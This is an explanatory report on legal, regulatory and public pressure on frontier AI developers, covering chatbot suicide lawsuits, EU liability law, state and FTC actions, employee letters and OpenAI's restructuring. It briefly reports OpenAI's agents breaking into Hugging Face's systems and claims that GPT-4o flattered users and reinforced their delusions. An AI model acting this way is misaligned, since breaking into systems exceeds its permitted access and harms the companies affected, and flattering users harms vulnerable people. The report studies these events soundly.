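Lawyers disagree about what the ruling decided. *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) reports that the court found the app to be a product, while Mondaq says the question remained open. Both are partly right, because the judge was only deciding whether Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a claim. According to *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026), the judge refused to let the defendants appeal immediately. Garcia settled with Character Technologies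 and Google in January 2026. No higher court reviewed the ruling, so other judges may follow it but don't have to.

Developers still contest product liability for chatbots. In May 2026, in a suit by a father whose son had died by suicide, Google argued that product liability is not suited to a chatbot's changing answers (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)).

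### The American cases so far

| Case | Alleged harm | Main ruling | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Claims about the app's design could proceed | Settled |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Suicide of a 16-year-old | One judge to coordinate it with 11 other cases | No known ruling on whether OpenAI is liable |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | A man's murder of his mother and his suicide | Federal suit could continue beside a state one | No known ruling on whether OpenAI is liable |
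| Florida State University suits against OpenAI | Mass shooting | None known | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the amended claims |

In February 2026 the San Francisco court put twelve cases, including *Raine*, before one judge under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Coordination saves the parties from arguing the same points twelve times but does not decide who is right. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists the main open questions, including whether ChatGPT is a product and whether its design was defective. According to National Law Review, the claimants say OpenAI rushed out a model that flattered users and reinforced their delusions. Only two of the eight people in the original request for coordination were minors, so protections for teenagers would not have helped the other six.

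The *Lyons* ruling, which is narrower than its headlines suggest, concerned whether a federal court should defer to a state case over the same events. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to defer because whether ChatGPT contributed to the mother's death is a different question from whether it contributed to her son's suicide, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Federal courts defer to such state cases only in "exceptional" circumstances, Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports.

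The Florida State University suits will test whether a developer is liable to people who never used its product. In October OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company isn't liable for a criminal's use of factual information (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The claimants amended their complaints, and on 25 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended versions as well (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

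Meta and YouTube have already lost a similar argument in California, where a jury found them liable for harm to a young user and the judge upheld the verdict on 9 June 2026. Meta expects to win on appeal. Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from claims over content that other people post. But the judge found enough evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the user whatever the content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Section 230 should help chatbot developers even less, because their own models write the answers.

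Lawsuits have probably changed some products before any judgment. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. It later stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, a change Thubron attributes to the suit, but loosened other mental health restrictions a month afterwards. Character Technologies ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, while *Garcia* was pending. The company lost users as a result, so the change is better evidence of the lawsuits' influence than a promise would be, but legislators and regulators were also pressing the company.

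Courts move more slowly than the companies they judge. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model at issue in several of these suits, from ChatGPT in February 2026, the same month the cases came before a single judge.

### Harm by autonomous agents

No known court ruling has decided whether a developer must pay for harm caused by an autonomous agent. The closest decisions concern simpler systems. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a passenger about C$800 because the chatbot on its website had misinformed him about fares. But that case was against the company that deployed the chatbot and did not involve a frontier model's developer.

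If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the company could sue the developer for negligence or under laws against computer intrusion. But negligence law often gives no compensation for purely financial loss, and many intrusion laws require intent, which is hard to attribute to a developer that did not know what its agent was doing. Since January 2026, defendants in California cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though the claimant must still prove the other elements of the claim.

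### The EU Product Liability Directive

American judges are still debating whether software is a product. EU Directive 2024/2853 classifies it as one, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules, but a developer that substantially modifies one may bring it under the new ones.

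Liability is strict. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Two rules make this easier:

- Disclosure: once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
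- Burden of proof: the court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely gets the benefit of a presumption. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

A frontier model is an obvious candidate for the complexity rule, since even its developer cannot fully explain its answers. The AI Act may also help claimants, because a court could presume that a model was defective if its developer breached its safety duties under the Act.

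If the developer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative instead. The directive sets no overall cap on damages. A developer is generally not liable for defects that arose after a product went on sale, unless they came from its own software updates or its failure to supply security updates.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, or loss of data they don't use professionally. A business attacked by an AI agent can't claim, and neither can someone who has only lost money. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for that product.

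National governments had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. If a government is late, a claimant in that country can't rely directly on the directive against a private company.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims based on fault. It would have set its own rules on disclosure and presumed causation when a defendant had broken a duty of care. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Companies, and people whose losses fall outside the product directive, must therefore rely on national law, which differs across the EU's 27 countries.

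### State attorneys general

A state attorney general can sue under general consumer protection law, which bans companies from misleading customers. The state usually has to prove that a claim such as "safe for teenagers" was misleading, but not that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest thing to prove in the Raines' case.

In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Altman, according to *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* (Hindustan Times). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction on 28 September. The injunction would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building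 new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). No decision appears to have been reported.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI answered that it had already built in protections for children and that policy should cover the whole industry.

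The states want penalties, damages and any profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also want a court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Such an order would cover training and internal deployment, which the state disclosure laws leave to the developer, and would work much like a licensing scheme run by a judge. The states are least likely to win this demand, because consumer law concerns what a company sells and tells customers, and a judge in Iowa would hesitate to supervise research in California.

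The states also claim public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that endangers a whole community. A California appeals court has refused to let four school districts bring nuisance claims against social media companies, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The ruling is a bad sign for the states, but it doesn't settle their claim, because states often have broader authority than school districts to sue for public nuisance.

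A settlement is more likely than a court-ordered halt to research. In August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child safety measures to settle claims by nearly every state, though Florida and New Mexico rejected the deal. Levy notes that Meta then urged competitors to adopt similar measures. A company that has accepted costly conditions has an interest in its rivals accepting them too.

### The Federal Trade Commission

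The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the AI industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. No public charges are known to have followed.

The FTC can demand documents and testimony, then drop the matter, settle or sue. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence under the general ban, but a settlement can impose duties for up to 20 years, with fines for breaking them. A settlement can also require a company to delete its models. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face recognition algorithms that it had developed with users' photos. A similar order against a frontier developer would destroy an asset worth billions, so the developer would fight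 it hard.

The agency's recent record makes that unlikely. In December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, a small company that makes an AI writing tool, and cited the Trump administration's policy of not burdening AI. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force, so the investigation may depend on what the White House wants from developers at the time.

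### Deterring a catastrophe

Anthropic could afford its $1.5 billion settlement with authors, but a disaster could cost more than any developer owns. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a disaster does $1 trillion in harm and the developer has $100 billion in assets. A 1% chance of that disaster costs society an expected $10 billion, but the developer expects to pay at most $1 billion. If victims can prove causation only half the time, that falls to $0.5 billion, or 5% of the expected harm. A higher share price would not solve the problem, because much of a developer's value lies in future sales, which a disaster would wipe out. If the disaster also destroyed the courts or killed the people who would sue, the developer would pay nothing.

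In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse, even if the developer had not acted maliciously. Developers would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe in advance, because after one they might be unable to pay or the courts might no longer function. Weil also wants courts to treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. This would make developers strictly liable for the resulting harm, even if they had taken reasonable care.

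Using the same invented figures, suppose the developer also has a 20% chance of a smaller accident that does $100 million in damage and reveals the same danger. If victims can always prove causation, the developer leaves $9 billion of the $10 billion risk out of its calculation. A punitive award of $45 billion after the smaller accident would make up the difference, since 20% of $45 billion is $9 billion. If victims win only half the time, the missing amount rises to $9.5 billion and the necessary award to $95 billion, almost everything the company has.

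American courts would probably strike down either award. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and $45 billion is 450 times $100 million. In 2007 it added that juries may not punish a company for harm to people outside the case, which makes it even harder to defend punishment for harm that never happened. A statute that set the formula in advance might overcome some of these objections, because the Court was partly concerned with fair warning.

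The risk is also hard to estimate. If the true chance of disaster were 0.1% instead of 1%, the right award would be $4.5 billion instead of $45 billion, and AI experts' estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten. Developers would have a strong reason to hide small accidents if each could cost them $45 billion. Weil's proposal would therefore work best alongside incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

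Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey of the research organisation RAND concluded in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024) that developers already face considerable liability under existing law, and that neglecting the industry's leading safety practices could increase it substantially. They also found that the law is uncertain and varies from state to state. That uncertainty might lead cautious developers to test more, but others might see a good chance that they will never have to pay.

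### Insurance, safe harbours and bills

A state could require developers to carry insurance, as it does drivers. Insurers would charge riskier developers more and might require tests or inspections before covering them. In the illustration, $20 billion of cover would raise the money available to victims from $100 billion to $120 billion. A fair premium for a 1% risk would be about $200 million, which might pay for a useful outside inspection but is only 2% of the $10 billion in expected harm. Compulsory insurance would help more with accidents costing a few billion dollars than with the trillion-dollar case.

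Insurers may not want to cover harm from AI. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from ordinary business policies.

Nuclear power offers a model for sharing a risk that no single insurer will take. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If damages from an accident exceed that, all the operators contribute to a pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to watch each other's safety. But the act caps the industry's liability at roughly $16 billion, so a similar law for AI could protect developers from the largest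 claims.

A safe harbour protects a developer from some claims if it follows a recognised standard. Supporters say it rewards good practice and makes clear to companies what courts will expect. The AI law in force in Texas since January 2026 has a version that gives companies a defence against the state if they follow federal guidance on managing AI risk. If the standard is weak, developers may do no more than it requires. If they could earn protection by following their own safety plans, they would have even more reason to promise little. A milder version would let a court count compliance as evidence of care without treating it as decisive.

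Two bills in Congress take opposite approaches. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products under federal law and let individuals, states and the federal government sue over defective ones. It would settle the question left open in *Garcia*, but it would not ensure that a bankrupt developer could pay. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish details of how the systems work and where they fail. Neither bill is known to have become law, and any bill that Congress does not pass before its session ends in early January 2027 must be reintroduced. A broad federal preemption law could matter more than either bill, because it might cancel state tort claims along with state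 AI rules.

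## Bringing demands from workers, investors and campaigners to a developer

Most people who want a developer to change course cannot order it to. An engineer, a subscriber or a protester has to persuade someone who can, such as the chief executive, the board or a public official. Their success depends largely on what the decision-maker would lose by refusing.

Developers often answer such demands with statements that are easy to mistake for action. A scale of five steps helps to judge how far a demand has got:

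1. Acknowledged: the developer responds in public.
2. Promised: it commits to something specific enough that outsiders could later catch it failing.
3. Adopted: it changes a product, a contract, a policy or its legal structure.
4. Independently verified: someone outside the company's control confirms the change.
5. Still in force a year later.

A change can last for years without anyone checking it, so some demands reach the fifth step without the fourth.

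### Letters, resignations and threats to leave

Employees who object to a project usually start with their managers. If that fails, they can collect signatures for a letter, speak to the press or a regulator, or resign. Executives make the decision, and they have reason to listen because experienced AI researchers are scarce and rivals want to hire them.

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract under which Google's AI helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The principles were company policy, so Google could change them, and in February 2025, more than six years later, it removed the pledge on weapons.

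OpenAI's staff showed much greater power in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell some of their shares. Staff can evidently overrule a board, though not necessarily in favour of caution.

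OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. It abandoned the practice in May 2024, after the news site Vox exposed it. The next month, according to The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter, six of them anonymously. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Engadget lists their four demands: no retaliation against staff who raise safety concerns, an anonymous way to alert the public and regulators, a culture of open criticism, and no agreements that stop employees from speaking out.

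OpenAI welcomed the debate and published its policy on raising concerns that October. California later included some of the protection in SB 53. Since January 2026, the law has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law mainly protects staff whose job is to manage those dangers, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem might have to rely on weaker general laws.

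### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They were worried about AI systems that design their successors faster than people can understand or control them. A copy of the list saved that evening had 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Willison later put the total at 1,324.

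The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But the signatories were a small part of the workforce. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn figures, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He also notes that SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing.

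The signatories asked the US government, not their employers, to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down at once. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies might be safer if they slowed down together, but one that slows down alone loses ground to the rest. Experts told Nolan that the developers therefore wanted a neutral party to check that everyone was slowing down. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI signatory, mentioned that a joint slowdown without the government might also break antitrust law.

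OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that the world might at some point need to pace AI, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic wrote that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. Neither endorsement named a level of danger at which the company would slow down, set a date or changed the company's current plans. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, both companies had already called in June for ways to slow development, so the statement was not what brought them to that position.

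The vague wording helped to attract signatures, but it also concealed disagreements. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow down if people are to survive, while a colleague who also signed was against stopping. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction, accused the signatories of softening the danger with phrases such as "strengthen oversight", which he thought made the problem look manageable by ordinary means. thezvi agreed that the text was soft but defended the choice, arguing that a blunter letter would have lost important names, which is probably true. But the vague wording also means that a government could satisfy many signatories with measures that others would consider useless.

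The closest Washington has come to a result is its new dialogue with Beijing, which so far sets no limits on developers, and nobody in the government appears to have credited the letter for it. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying he expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

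Petitions from outside the industry have gathered far more signatures but have been no more successful. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked all AI developers to pause the largest training runs for six months, but none did. Its 2025 letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence attracted over 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety.

### Investors, customers and protesters

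A shareholder in an American listed company can put a proposal to the annual meeting after holding $25,000 of shares for a year, or a smaller amount for longer. Shareholders vote on the proposal, but the result is usually not binding on the board. In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital used such proposals to ask Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta to report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI. Each proposal received less than a fifth of the votes. Neither could pass against the founders' wishes, because Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a little over half of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% at Meta.

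Investors in private companies have to bargain directly, by asking for conditions or refusing to join the next funding round. But few have a reason to demand slower growth. Amazon and Google, for example, have invested in Anthropic and also rent it computing power, so they earn more when it trains and sells more.

Customers can act much faster than investors. But if a developer has $20 billion in annual revenue and a million subscribers paying $20 a month cancel, it loses $240 million a year, or 1.2% of its revenue. Organisers would need far more people than that to do serious damage, and those who switch to a rival may be paying another company to do the same thing. Losing a few large business customers could cost the developer more, but those customers would probably care most about price and reliability.

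When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a model they were attached to, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. The reversal lasted about six months. It went against the wishes of many safety campaigners, because GPT-4o is the model at issue in several of the lawsuits over suicides. Customers are good at getting a product they want, but most of the people a dangerous model might hurt are not its customers.

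Protesters have little leverage over a developer except bad publicity. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and demanded that it stop trying to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, asking its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise not to release new frontier models if the other developers agreed to stop too. Trazzi ended his strike after about a week because of his health, and Reichstadter stopped after 30 days. The strikes received press coverage around the world, but neither company agreed to the demands and both went on releasing models. Some Google DeepMind executives signed "Pacing the Frontier" ten months later, though no evidence connects that to the hunger strikes.

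### Charity law and the restructuring of OpenAI

Campaigners had more success when they found officials who could block something OpenAI wanted. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and later created a company under the charity's control to raise money from investors. In 2024 it planned to free the company from that control. Investors wanted a simpler structure, and SoftBank could reduce its planned investment if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025.

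A charity has no owners who can sue if its directors misuse its assets, so American law makes state attorneys general responsible for doing so. Delaware had authority because OpenAI was incorporated there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Attorney General Kathy Jennings represented the charity's beneficiaries, in OpenAI's case "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that operate or hold assets in his state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere. Either attorney general could have sued to stop the recapitalization.

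Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and financial advisers. Dozens of California foundations, charities and labour groups petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees asked both attorneys general to keep the charity in control. The consumer group Public Citizen went further in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, arguing that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit business since at least November 2023 and urging the officials to reject a plan to give the charity a $100 billion stake in the company.

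On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all, a decision it said it made after talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Ten days later OpenAI (2025) told Bonta in a letter that it was complying fully with the law and that many of the petitioners' arguments would fail if the facts were presented fairly. The two attorneys general's offices negotiated with OpenAI for several more months, and in late October they agreed not to object to a revised plan, which is weaker than approving it.

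Bonta's agreement, published by the California Attorney General (2025), contains most of the terms:

- The charity appoints and can remove the company's directors.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and may not consider shareholders' profits.
- The charity's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
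- Within a year, at least one more of the charity's directors must serve only on the charity's board.
- OpenAI must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a move out of California, and must pay for experts to review these.
- Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the company must report publicly on its mission every year.

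OpenAI's reversal in May is good evidence that the attorneys general changed its conduct, since it had announced the opposite plan and gave its talks with them as a reason for the change. The safety terms are weaker evidence, because OpenAI's board had given the committee its powers in September 2024, more than a year before the agreement. The attorneys general made that existing arrangement harder to abandon, but they did not gain the right to stop a release themselves. Directors whom OpenAI had chosen, several of whom sat on both boards, would still decide.

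Campaigners did not get the independent charity that some had wanted. According to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), the OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the company, worth some $130 billion, and critics said it was still unclear how the foundation would stay independent. The agreement also lets the foundation's board give up the special shares that provide its control, as long as it notifies Bonta first.

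Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, so it is probably still in force after 13 months. A San Francisco court can settle disputes over it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has kept every term, because its meetings with Bonta's office are private. Campaigners could not repeat the strategy against Anthropic, Google or Meta, which have never been charities.

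### Public opinion and the 2026 elections

Voters can influence a developer by electing people who will regulate it, and surveys show wide support for regulation. In the largest, reported by Anthropic (2026), the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025. Of those surveyed, 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how people develop and use the technology, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts.

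Respondents also chose three measures from a list of ways to help ensure that companies develop AI in humanity's interest. Of the respondents, 47% chose legal liability for harm, 44% chose putting safety before growth, and 27% chose slowing development for safety. Many of the other 73% may also have supported a slowdown but preferred three other measures. Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, which covers chance variation in the sample but not differences between people who join online panels and everyone else.

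The November 2026 elections showed that AI could affect how people voted, though mostly because of data centres. According to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their choice for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Lau and colleagues describe the same poll as covering both AI and data centres. The difference matters because a voter who is angry about electricity bills is not asking for better tests of frontier models. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, based on interviews with thousands of voters, also found that data centres were a major factor for over half, though not the most important one.

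TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment and 13% expressed distrust of AI or its makers. Opponents were more likely to support Democrats, even after the researchers allowed for party and ideology. This doesn't prove that data centres won the election for Democrats, because candidates had campaigned on the issue and some voters may have taken their view of it from the party they already preferred.

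Politicians can respond to public demands before an election. Greg Abbott said in 2025 that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", but he paused new data centres three months before the election. Members of Congress have so far responded with plans. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety, Lau and colleagues report, while some incoming Democratic committee leaders are resisting a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, and no developer is known to have changed a model because of the election result.

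### Political spending by the industry

Developers and their investors also make demands of politicians, and have far more money than most campaigners. Much of their political spending goes through super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light national rules on AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

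The companies also pay lobbyists to meet lawmakers and officials. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, almost seven times its 2023 total, and Meta reported about $24 million. These figures leave out lobbying in the states, where legislators have passed most of the laws on frontier AI.

Anthropic has funded the other side. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards (Anthropic 2026). That was about a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised the year before. Anthropic later made a second donation. It says the group may use the money only for public education and policy work, and not to influence the election of any candidate. Such a restriction can still free other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's support for regulation may be sincere, but when AI companies fund both sides, politicians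 still hear mainly from them.

Money did not guarantee victory. Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters in November rejected candidates backed by the data-centre industry, and TPM reports that voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit construction. Lobbyists may do better on technical bills that few voters follow, such as the detailed rules on audits and incident reports that Congress has yet to write.

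### Consultations by the developers

A developer can also ask the public what it wants. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training a chatbot. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and voted on each other's. The organisers turned the most widely supported ones into a constitution, and about half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own.

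Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on its own constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. Anthropic did not sell these research models, but in March 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. This is a rare case of a developer using a public answer to train a commercial frontier model. The principle was one among dozens, however, and Anthropic chose which one to add. In January 2026 the company replaced the list with a much longer constitution written by its staff.

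The 2025 survey of 51,993 people, which Anthropic calls the Public Record, reached far more people but gave them less influence. They answered questions the company had set. In its account of the results, Anthropic named no change to a model and instead pointed to proposals it had made to governments, including mandatory safety tests and a power to block or recall dangerous models. In *Inviting hard questions* (July 2026), Anthropic asked the public for more questions and promised to report what it does about them, though it has not promised to follow a majority's wishes on anything. Outsiders will be able to check any specific actions it names.

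### How far each demand got

| Demand | Who decided | Furthest result | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End Google's work on Project Maven (2018) | Google's executives | Adopted, and still in force a year later | Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 |
| Protect employees who give warnings (2024) | Developers and California's legislature | Adopted in part | The state law mainly protects staff who manage catastrophic risks |
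| Build tools to pace AI, "Pacing the Frontier" (2026) | US government | Acknowledged by OpenAI and Anthropic | No such tools yet, and no duty on any developer |
| Report on AI misinformation (2024) | Shareholders of Alphabet and Meta | Rejected | Founders control the votes |
| Restore GPT-4o (2025) | OpenAI's executives | Adopted, and customers could verify it | Lasted about six months |
| Stop building more powerful AI, hunger strikes (2025) | Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Press coverage, but no known commitment | Refusal cost the companies little |
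| Keep OpenAI under its charity's control (2025) | Attorneys general and OpenAI's board | Adopted after official review, and probably still in force a year later | OpenAI's own directors exercise the safety powers |
| Limit AI and data centres, midterm elections (2026) | Congress, states and local voters | Local limits adopted; federal action only promised | No known change to a frontier model |
| Add the public's principles to Claude's constitution (2023) | Anthropic | One adopted, and still in force a year later by Anthropic's account | Anthropic replaced the list in 2026 |
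| Put safety before growth, Public Record (2025) | Anthropic | Acknowledged | No change to a model named |

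## Bringing demands from people in other countries to a developer

Anthropic surveyed only Americans for its Public Record, and only Americans helped write its 2023 constitution. Yet the company said in September 2025 that almost 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. A user in Nairobi or Sydney can't vote for the members of Congress who might regulate Anthropic or the attorneys general who bargained with OpenAI. Neither can people there who have never used a chatbot but might be harmed by one.

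### Whether everyone affected should have a say

The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that people in other countries should have a say in decisions that affect them. A group can't choose its members by voting, because it would first have to decide who may vote on that question. Goodin therefore looks for a reason to accept the electorates that already exist. He argues that people who live in the same country tend to affect one another's interests, so having interests at stake must be what entitles a person to a vote. Philosophers call this the all-affected principle.

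Goodin then argues that the affected include everyone whom any of the possible choices might affect, since who is actually affected depends on what the voters choose. On most questions, that is nearly everyone in the world. Goodin accepts this conclusion but doesn't expect a world electorate soon. As second-best solutions, he suggests limiting what a country may decide alone or making it compensate the outsiders it harms.

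In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that being affected by a decision does not in itself entitle someone to a vote on it. If four men propose to a woman, her answer affects all of them, but none of them gets a vote. A developer could make the same argument about a product it builds with its own money. The argument is weaker if the product might injure strangers, because people do not usually have a right to decide alone how much danger to put others in.

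In *Democracy's Domain* (2009), David Miller objects to forming a new electorate for each question, because democracy needs voters who trust one another and expect to keep making decisions together. Other philosophers would give a vote on a law only to the people it binds. By that test, Australians have no claim to vote on California's SB 53, which binds Anthropic but not them.

These objections are mainly about voting. People can also have a say through a right to learn of an accident, to complain to someone with power over the company, or to claim compensation. People abroad have mostly sought these more modest rights from AI developers.

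### The boomerang

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink studied groups whose own governments would not listen to them. In the 1970s, for example, Argentina's military government refused to account for people it had abducted. Human rights groups sent evidence to organisations and politicians abroad, and the United States cut military aid to Argentina. Keck and Sikkink call this the boomerang pattern, because the demand leaves the country and returns as foreign pressure on its government.

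With frontier AI, the target is usually an American company and the blocked group is outside the United States. The group needs an ally with some power over the company. The group's own government may control access to a valuable market, while an American organisation can go to Congress, a court or the press.

Keck and Sikkink found that campaigns did best when they concerned physical harm to vulnerable people and a short chain of events linked that harm to someone responsible. A teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot fits that description, but a gradual loss of office jobs in the Philippines would not, even if it affected far more people.

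### Complaints to a person's own regulator

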